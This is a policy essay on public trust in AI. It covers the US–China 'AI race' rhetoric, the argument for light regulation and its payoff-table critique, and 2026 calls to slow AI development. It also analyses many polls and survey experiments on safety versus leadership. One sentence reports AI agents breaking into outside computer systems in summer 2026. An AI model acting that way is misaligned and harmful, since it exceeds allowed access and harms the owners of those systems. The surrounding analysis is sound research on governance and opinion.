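The experiments support the claim that a film can give people a clearer idea of a machine, and possibly that reminding fans of killer-robot films strengthens their objections to such weapons. To show that AI fiction makes people mistrustful, researchers would have to assign people at random to watch films with hostile AI, friendly AI or no AI. They would need several films of each kind, because if they compared only *The Terminator* with *Star Wars*, any difference in attitudes might be due to something other than the robots, such as a gloomy ending.

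Researchers should ask separately about each kind of trust and about concern, because a film like *Blade Runner* could improve opinions of the machines and worsen opinions of the company that makes them. They should also repeat the questions after several weeks, as Appel and colleagues did.

Such a study would need far more than 56 people. Suppose that half of the public mistrusts AI companies and that a film raises this share by five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, researchers would need about

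2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people in each group. The number 0.84 in the formula corresponds to the 80% chance. Three groups would therefore require more than 4,700 viewers, each willing to sit through a whole film.

Testing the effect of long exposure is harder but possible. PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* describes an experiment with 89 Italian high school students, some of whom read the *Hunger Games* books as part of their lessons during the school year. Researchers could do the same with novels about AI, but they would have to improve the design. The students who read the books also met to discuss them, while the others did not, so an effect could have come from the discussions. Giving the other students different books to read and discuss would solve this problem.

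Even an experiment in which people read AI fiction for a year would measure only the effect of additional fiction, because researchers cannot find adults who have never encountered stories like *The Terminator*. They could come closer to measuring the full effect by following children who are too young to know the famous plots as they grow up with different amounts of science fiction at home. But parents choose what their children watch, and parents who love robot films probably also talk about robots, so the effect of the films would be hard to separate from the effect of those conversations.

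## How governments and companies present AI as a race

Since 2017, governments have described AI as a contest that their own country must lead or win, and companies have cited this contest when asking for lighter rules and more public money. Fiction seems to explain little of the public's mistrust of AI, but that alone does not show that race rhetoric causes it.

### The official documents

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan for AI up to 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to build China's "first-mover advantage". China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some AI technologies by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council admitted that China still lacked high-end chips and major original results. It also promised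 laws, ethical norms and "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, so it saw regulation as part of the plan rather than a handicap.

Six weeks later President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected online audience at more than a million pupils. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In a less famous part of his answer, Putin also opposed a monopoly and said that Russia would share its know-how if it took the lead (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*).

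The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. In 2021 it warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and, according to The Washington Times (2021), demanded that the country win the AI competition with China. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission. Its 15 members included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which stood to gain from more spending on AI. VentureBeat reports that the members from Microsoft and Google abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

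The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" above its title. It opens with President Donald Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction, quoted in Time (2025), compares AI with the space race that the United States won. The NSCAI's *Final Report* had rejected that comparison, partly because AI is not a single breakthrough. AI also has no obvious endpoint comparable to a moon landing.

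The plan treated many rules as obstacles. It told the government's budget office to lead a search for regulations to revise or repeal, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also aimed to withhold federal AI money from states with burdensome AI rules, though Construction Dive reports an exception for "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the plan would thwart state efforts to protect people from biased AI in hiring, health care and policing, according to Space Daily.

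### How companies took up the argument

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the industry's use of the race argument to 2017. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that his claim about China was only a sales pitch.

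Others used the race as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data. A press photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook warned that new competition laws would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter with a similar warning. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the largest technology companies.

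The same argument later appeared in debates about AI safety. In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models before release. According to Transformer, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for AI training.

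Companies have used the race to defend opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China falls behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The wish to beat China can justify either policy, so the choice between them must depend on something else, such as a view of what winning means or an interest in selling chips.

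Transformer discloses a connection to the events it describes. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, which helped to shape President Biden's policy of restricting China's access to chips. The article accepts that some people who use the race argument sincerely believe it. An argument can be sound even when the person making it profits from it, so the race argument needs to be examined on its merits.

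### The argument for light regulation

Senator Ted Cruz gave a short version of the argument in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China are in a race to develop AI.
2. The country that leads will gain a decisive advantage.
3. Regulation slows the country that adopts it.
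4. Therefore, the United States should regulate AI lightly.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security matters most and asks whether deregulation would improve it.

#### Is there a race?

The US and Chinese governments both act as if they were competing. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. President Xi Jinping told Chinese officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged them to master advanced chips. Two countries can be in a race without both announcing it, and a country that waited for proof might already have lost by the time the proof came.

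However, the two countries may be pursuing different goals. Transformer points out that China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. Its priorities are economic growth and the problems of an ageing population, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a single AGI project. But the heads of some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. The evidence is therefore stronger for intense competition than for a race to a single goal.

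American officials do not agree on the goal either. Members of the Biden administration feared that China would build AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and his colleague David Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology. Selling more chips abroad helps the United States win by Sacks's definition, but it could also help China build AGI first.

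#### How much does the lead matter?

The national-security case for leading is strong. A government with better AI than its rivals could find weaknesses in their computer networks, analyse more intelligence and plan military operations faster. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel compares AI's likely effect on world power with that of nuclear weapons. A democracy that holds back cannot make an authoritarian state do the same, and may then face a better-armed rival that uses AI for surveillance and propaganda. A large lead might also prevent war. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, whom Abiri cites, argued that peace is more likely when one country is far more powerful than the others, because it can get its way without a war and no sensible rival would attack it.

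A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months on safety tests and still be in front, but the same delay is much harder to accept when rivals are level. The leader can also negotiate with more bargaining power. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a group of allied countries advance quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that became democratic.

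Abiri argues that no lead in AI will last long. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of AI models, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted far more private investment. Published research, openly available models and staff who change jobs all spread new methods quickly.

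These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and chatbot popularity is a poor measure of military advantage. Defenders of the race argument also have reasons to expect future leads to last longer. The largest data centres cost many billions of dollars, chip controls may become more effective, and customers find it expensive to change suppliers. A small lead could also grow instead of shrinking as AI systems do more of the work of AI research. Whether a lead is decisive depends heavily on that last possibility, which can't be settled by comparing two past years.

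#### Does regulation slow the leader?

Safety tests and paperwork take time and money, and small companies have less of both. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be very expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. But he argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision received authorisation 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms.

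Both examples compare good regulation with slower regulation, so they cannot show that regulated companies move faster than unregulated ones. Abiri also cites a survey of investors as early evidence about AI rules, but the survey was about digital assets.

Since 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, although American executives and officials often suggest that Chinese companies face no restraint. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators completed their assessment, which supports the premise that regulation slows companies down. But later approvals often took only weeks, and Chinese officials had already removed a general licensing requirement from their draft rules, so the extent of the slowdown depends a great deal on how the regulation is designed.

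#### What the argument leaves out

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Light regulation makes a country safer only if the extra speed protects it more than stricter rules would. A powerful AI system is a doubtful military asset if its operators cannot control it or a rival can steal it.

Suppose that the United States is six months ahead of China and that thorough safety tests would take each country two months. The table shows the American lead depending on which countries run the tests.

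| | China tests | China does not test |
|---|---|---|
| United States tests | 6 months | 4 months |
| United States does not test | 8 months | 6 months |

The United States and China each gain two months by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. If both governments care only about the lead, both will skip them. The American lead is then six months, the same as if both had tested, but both countries' systems are less safe. Abiri calls this mutually assured deregulation.

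An agreement to test would leave both countries better off, but each would need to know that the other was keeping it. US officials have rejected a global pause because they expect authoritarian rivals to ignore it. Their objection is reasonable where nobody can check compliance, but it supports finding better ways to check as well as moving faster. It also does not apply to precautions that take little time.

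Talk of a race may itself make agreement harder. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that even if no race exists, the rhetoric can discourage careful discussion of how to govern AI and persuade other countries to start racing. They distinguish these dangers from those of a real race, such as neglect of safety and a greater risk of conflict. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the first line of America's Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark is weak evidence, but it fits Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning.

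### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing AI development in the United States would only give power to adversaries. By 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems, he was calling for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. He promised that Anthropic would admit the evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

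Trump refused to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". But on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

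On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police". On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

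The accord fits the argument for light regulation, since it relies on the companies to restrain themselves. The dialogue with China departs from that argument a little, because it treats some AI risks as a shared problem. But neither agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

### How race rhetoric might change trust

Race rhetoric could lower trust in several ways. Most simply, people who hear leaders promise to win may conclude that safety comes second. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, knows that her firm makes more mistakes when it rushes to finish a building. If she hears that America must win the AI race and that the government is removing rules, she may expect AI companies to make more mistakes too.

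People may also conclude that the government has sided with the companies it should be supervising. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from companies that stood to benefit. Several technology companies had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, a campaigner at the consumer group Public Citizen called one of the administration's AI measures a "giveaway to Big Tech" that put profits ahead of public safety.

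Military language could make people think of AI as a weapon. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which had a large Pentagon contract, used a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". This might make AI seem more sinister to readers who had thought of it as a tool for office work.

The same rhetoric could instead make people more supportive. Americans who are proud of the moon landings may like the idea of another national achievement. Others may dislike American AI companies but prefer them to Chinese ones, and so accept weaker rules to stay ahead. They would not necessarily trust the companies more, but they might think the country would fall behind if it acted on its mistrust.

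All of these effects are hypotheses, and they lead to different predictions that researchers could test in a survey experiment.

| What the rhetoric might do | Attitude most likely to change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest that safety comes second | Lower trust in companies | A promise of independent safety tests in the same speech should reduce the effect |
| Suggest that government sides with industry | Lower trust in government to manage AI | A speech by an official should do more harm than the same speech by a scientist |
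| Link AI with weapons | More concern about effects | "AI war" should worry people more than "AI competition" |
| Appeal to national pride | Higher trust in companies | Praise for American inventions should work without any mention of China |
| Point to a shared rival | Less support for regulation | Naming China should matter more than praising America |

Criticism of the race rhetoric does not show that the rhetoric caused the critics' mistrust. *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, calls the race a myth that gives technology companies free rein to build polluting data centres. The group's members may have become more suspicious after hearing about the race, or they may have already opposed the data centres and attacked the race because supporters kept mentioning it.

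The effect may also depend on who is speaking. A Republican who trusts Trump could feel reassured by his promise of AI dominance, while a Democrat could be alarmed by it. If one group's trust rose by as much as the other's fell, a national poll would show no change, even though the promise had affected both groups.

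## What the public thinks of winning the AI race

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead the world in AI. When pollsters make them choose between that lead and safety, most choose safety. One person can consistently give both answers, because rating the lead as important is different from ranking it above safety, although the findings look contradictory in headlines.

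### Leadership on its own

In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 members of its survey panel how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the US national interest). According to *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% answered 6 or higher and 37% answered 10. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again answered 6 or higher. RAND funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

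RAND concluded that the public appears to agree with the White House that winning the race should be a top national priority. The survey does not support such a strong conclusion. These questions did not mention any other priorities to weigh against leadership, and the 72% includes about 15% of respondents who answered 6 or 7, only a little above the middle of the scale.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% thought it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important.

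The two headline figures, 72% and 43%, differ so much mainly because RAND and Pew set different thresholds for support. Suppose Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, thinks American leadership would be useful but not vital. She gives RAND a 7, which puts her among the 72%, but tells Pew that leadership is somewhat important, which leaves her out of the 43%. If Pew had counted everyone who called leadership at least somewhat important, its figure would have been 77%. Enthusiasm for leading may also have fallen in the year between the surveys, but the questions are too different to tell.

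Many Americans think their country is behind. In Pew's survey, 36% said that China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said that the United States was, 18% considered them equal, and 33% were not sure. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a similar impression in a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019. Of those asked about China, 52% rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. Yet the chatbot rankings that Abiri cites put the best American model slightly ahead in early 2025.

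Pew's figures by gender and party suggest that the people who think China is ahead are not the keenest to catch up.

| Group | China is more advanced | US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Republicans | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats | 43% | 34% |

These are averages, so the people in each group who think China is ahead could still be the ones who care most about leading. But the figures make it doubtful that warnings about losing the race are enough to make people want to win it. Party loyalty may matter more, since Trump has made AI dominance one of his aims.

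RAND found that people who said they knew more about AI products thought American leadership in AI was more important, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, education and age. They were not clearly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND interprets this to mean that people value an American lead because of what AI offers and dislike a Chinese lead because of how they see China. That is plausible, but people who admire the technology may also be more likely to learn about it and to say they understand it.

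The largest differences are between age groups. Leading the world in AI was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and over, but to 26% of those under 30, 36% of whom gave it little or no importance. Older and younger people in the same survey were almost equally worried about AI. Concern about AI can therefore go with either view of the race. An older voter, for example, may worry about the effects of AI but worry more about how China would use it.

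### Leadership beside other goals

In late September 2026, AP-NORC asked Americans how important several goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. The results appear in Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and in the Associated Press story by Ortutay and Sanders. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

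Respondents rated each goal separately rather than ranking them, so they could have called them all extremely important. Competing with China did not lose support by appearing in a list. "Slightly under half" is close to the 43% who gave leadership a high rating in Pew's survey, which did not set it against other goals. Comparison with the other goals on the list shows that this rating is low for an aim of AI policy, more than 30 points below the rating for human control.

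A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign in early 2026 gave a similar result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that more people supported limiting AI and protecting copyright than believed America must lead China in technology. The campaign represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it had an interest in this result. AP-NORC has no such interest, and its similar finding makes the order of these goals more credible.

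The race with China also ranked low among Americans' worries before ChatGPT. The survey published in 2019 asked how important it was for governments and companies to manage 13 possible problems with AI. In *Additional data analysis results*, a US-China arms race shares tenth place with mistakes in diagnosing disease, well behind data privacy. However, the averages range only from 2.47 to 2.62, so people thought all 13 problems were important. Because respondents can rate every problem as important, pollsters turn to questions that force a choice.

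A mismatch between the government's aims and the public's could produce mistrust. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on it. The 67% is weak evidence of such an effect, because many of those people probably disapprove of Trump on most subjects. Stephanie Stewart, the teacher from Utah, rejected the idea that America must do something merely because China is doing it, and complained that the government was letting companies do whatever they wanted. Her remarks fit the prediction that race rhetoric makes people think officials have sided with industry, but she may have distrusted both before she heard of any race.

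### When people have to choose

Pollsters have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed in AI development several times since 2024, and each time more chose caution. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024, and TIME published the poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) covers two polls by the firm Change Research, where Swartz is head of product, of 2,299 registered voters in 2025 and 2,702 in 2026.

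| Poll | Option for caution | What the other side of the choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | "Taking a careful controlled approach", by keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | "Moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to get "extremely powerful AI" first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred caution |
| Swartz, March 2025 | Stricter rules at home | More competitive American companies | Majority for stricter rules |
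| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, to manage risks to the United States | Rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for care, 20% for speed |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules | A better chance of keeping the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |

The wording in the AI Policy Institute's poll favours caution. "Careful" and "controlled" are words of praise, while "as fast as possible" sounds reckless. More importantly, the cautious option includes keeping dangerous tools away from America's enemies, so a voter who cares only about national security could choose it without giving anything up. The option leaves out the risk of a careful country falling behind.

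Fewer people chose caution on another question in the same poll. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The remaining 27% chose neither. On this question, people could also choose safety without losing to China, since the United States would be restraining every other country.

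Fox News has no declared position on the speed of AI development, and it had a Democratic and a Republican polling firm run the survey together. Its question is more balanced because it gives a reason for each option. But it too leaves out the downside of each option, so someone who believes that careful American companies would stay ahead anyway can choose care without accepting that the US might lose its lead.

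Change Research came closer to posing a real trade-off by telling voters that strict rules might mean losing the lead. Its 2026 result is therefore the strongest sign in these polls that Americans would accept some risk to the lead. But Swartz's account of the question includes the word "potentially", so respondents could hope that the loss would never happen. Swartz gives neither the exact questions nor the size of the majorities, and a 51% majority would mean something very different from a 75% one. The article also doesn't name a client for either poll, so readers can't tell whether whoever paid for it had a stake in the answer.

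The AI Policy Institute attached attractive words to one side of its question and an unattractive consequence to the other. A pollster who wanted the opposite result could probably use the same method, without lying, to get more support for the race. For example, she could ask whether America should "lead the world in responsible AI" or "let China write the rules".

Naming China does not seem to make Americans much less cautious about AI. In May 2025, an Axios Harris poll asked 2,123 adults about the speed of AI development without mentioning any rival. According to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". This is similar to the results of the AI Policy Institute and Fox News polls, which both mentioned foreign competitors. But few people would oppose getting something right, so the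 similarity could be due to the favorable wording of the Axios Harris question. A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample the Fox News question and the other half the same question without the words about China.

The polls conflict on which generation is most cautious. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 74% of the youngest adults. But Balara reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want a careful approach. Older Americans may dislike haste as much as anyone unless the question mentions China. That would fit Pew's finding that they care most about leading, although the first two polls also differ in date, sample and wording.

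People who choose safety still care about the race. In Change Research's 2025 poll, majorities also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to possible adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, told TIME that voters want a "third way" between stopping AI and letting companies do as they please.

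Ruth's answers show how one set of opinions can lead to opposite headlines. She gives American leadership 7 out of 10, and RAND counts her as a supporter of the race. She tells AP-NORC that human control is extremely important and that competing with China is somewhat important. When Fox News makes her choose, she picks careful development because she thinks an untested program is useless. A politician could cite her first answer as support for speed and her last as support for strict rules.

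### Seven countries and nine choices

The opinion polls offer everyone the same two options. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata put their questions to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

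A computer randomly set the three features of each proposal for regulating AI: its purpose (to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Every respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a short text on the benefits and dangers of AI in that field.

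Across all seven countries, people chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation. This gap of about 12 percentage points was roughly four times the gap for either of the proposals' other two features.

#### What 56% means

The 56% figure understates the preference for safety over innovation, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When both aimed at safety, the respondent had to choose one and reject the other, so half of the safety proposals in those pairs were chosen whatever the respondent thought of safety. Only the pairs with different purposes show which purpose people prefer.

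Suppose first that the two purposes were equally likely and that the computer chose them independently for each proposal. Half of all pairs would then have the same purpose and half would have different ones. Let *w* be the share of the differing pairs in which safety wins. The overall success rate of safety proposals is the average of the two kinds of pair:

0.56 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *w*

Solving for *w* gives

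*w* = (0.56 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.62

On this assumption, people would choose safety over innovation in 62% of the pairs that offered both. The actual figure is slightly lower, because the software never showed two identical proposals. Removing those pairs left the purpose the same in about 43% of pairs and different in about 57%:

*w* = (0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 0.61

The same calculation for the United States, where the gap was 16.8 points, gives about 65%, so American respondents chose the innovation proposal over the safety one about one time in three. The majority for safety is clear, but smaller than the 75% or 80% in the polls by the AI Policy Institute and Fox News. One reason may be that "innovation" is a more attractive alternative to safety than going "as fast as possible". Another is that respondents sometimes accepted a purpose they liked less to get a feature they liked more,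 such as rules written by government.

#### Differences between countries

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of success. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Government rather than technology firms | International rather than national rules |
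|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg's figures establish that citizens prefer safety in five of the seven countries, though the two write that this is true of all seven. The estimates for India and China also suggest a preference for safety, but they are small and fall just short of the usual standard of evidence. They meet that standard only when the samples are not weighted to resemble each country's population.

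In the two countries that lead in AI, people did not favour international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views follow their country's competitive position, as they do in trade and environmental politics. If so, the race may have made people in both countries less willing to share control, even though Americans put safety first. However, the experiment cannot show that the race had this effect, because the countries it compares also differ in politics, wealth and news media.

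The American results do not fit American policy well. Lundgren and Tallberg describe that policy as national, focused on innovation and reliant on industry to regulate itself. Based on their estimates, US respondents would choose a proposal with those three features over a randomly chosen rival about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for an international, government-run proposal focused on safety. The current approach is therefore unpopular, but the public does not reject it outright.

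#### How far to trust the result

Dynata recruits people who sign up for surveys, so the sample has the usual weaknesses of opt-in panels. Many respondents were also careless, and in the United States 43% failed a test of whether they had read a question to the end. Random clicking makes every preference look weaker than it is, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the test.

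The order of the proposals influenced people's choices almost as much as safety did. People chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time and the safety proposal 56% of the time. The order did not distort the results, since safety came first as often as innovation. But changing the order could nearly cancel the preference for safety, so not everyone who expressed that preference held it deeply.

None of the proposals mentioned a rival, which is the largest limitation for the question of the race. "Technological innovation" might make an American think of new medicines rather than China. The questions about warfare come closest, because the text before them described both battlefield advantages and the danger of arms races. Across the seven countries, the preference for safety was slightly larger in the warfare questions (13.7 points) than in those about the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8),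 so thinking about military competition did not make people abandon safety. Researchers could test the race argument directly by adding a fourth feature that varies whether the country is likely to stay ahead of China.

#### Trust and the wish for safety

Lundgren and Tallberg also measured confidence in technology companies. People who saw AI as a risk tended to have less confidence in those companies, with a correlation of −0.37, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. They also had a stronger preference for safety. Mistrust and a dislike of putting innovation first therefore seem to go together, but the mistrust could come before the dislike. Someone who already doubts technology companies has good reason to reject a policy that relies on them, whether or not she has heard any race rhetoric.

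Even people with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred to have the government write the rules, so trusting a company does not always mean wanting it to regulate itself.

The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Officials and executives mostly belong to the first group, which might help explain why they find the argument for speed more convincing than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so the result needs confirming.

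### Messages about an arms race

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), the Governance of AI Program, a research group then at the University of Oxford, reported an experiment that varied what people read about the race. The researchers randomly divided 2,000 Americans into four groups of about 500. Everyone first read that leading analysts thought the United States and China were starting an AI arms race and spending billions of dollars on uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Three groups then read a short news article, and the fourth read nothing more.

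- **Staying ahead.** The first article argued for heavy investment in AI to keep America ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- **The risks of the race.** The second warned that an arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted the technology entrepreneur Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The third gave a similar warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who wanted AI to benefit everyone instead of destroying civilisation.

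All four groups then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, even if America had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, Americans weakly supported both cooperation and more military investment. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (the correlation was −0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. These people may have held a consistent view, since a government can build weapons while negotiating limits on them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

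Only the article about the risks of the race detectably changed opinions. It reduced support for military investment but had no clear effect on support for cooperation. Neither the official's call to stay ahead nor Hawking's appeal detectably changed support for investment.

#### The missing unit

According to the chapter, the article about risks reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", but it is not clear what this figure measures. If, for example, 60% of the group without an article had agreed, a fall of 27 percentage points would leave 33%, while a fall of 27% of the original share would leave about 44%. The figure could also refer to average scores on a scale of agreement, in which case it would not show how many people changed sides. The appendix, *Additional data analysis results*, checks whether the articles affected how many people skipped the questions, but it does not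 give the fall in agreement in other terms.

The direction of the result is more useful than its size, but even the direction should be treated with some caution. The researchers tested three articles against two policies, making six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. It is also odd that Musk's warning worked and Hawking's did not, since both men warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The speaker may have mattered, Hawking's hopeful words may have softened his warning, or one of the two results may be a fluke.

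The chapter also claims, on thin evidence, that people who read the article about risks were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The correlation between support for the two policies was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the group that read no article. With about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

#### What the experiment says about trust

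The call to stay ahead of China had no detectable effect, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that race rhetoric persuades people. But the researchers had already told everyone, including the comparison group, that an arms race was beginning. The official's article may have added little because that message had already influenced them. A comparison group that read about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have allowed a better test of the rhetoric as a whole.

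The researchers reported how the articles affected support for policies, not trust. A reader could oppose military spending because she fears a war but still trust the American government to manage AI well. The same survey also asked whom people trusted to develop AI in the public interest. The US military and university researchers tied as the most trusted, ahead of technology companies and the US civilian government. This makes it harder to assume that linking AI with national defence must make Americans suspicious of it, although the survey was conducted before ChatGPT and Trump's second presidency.

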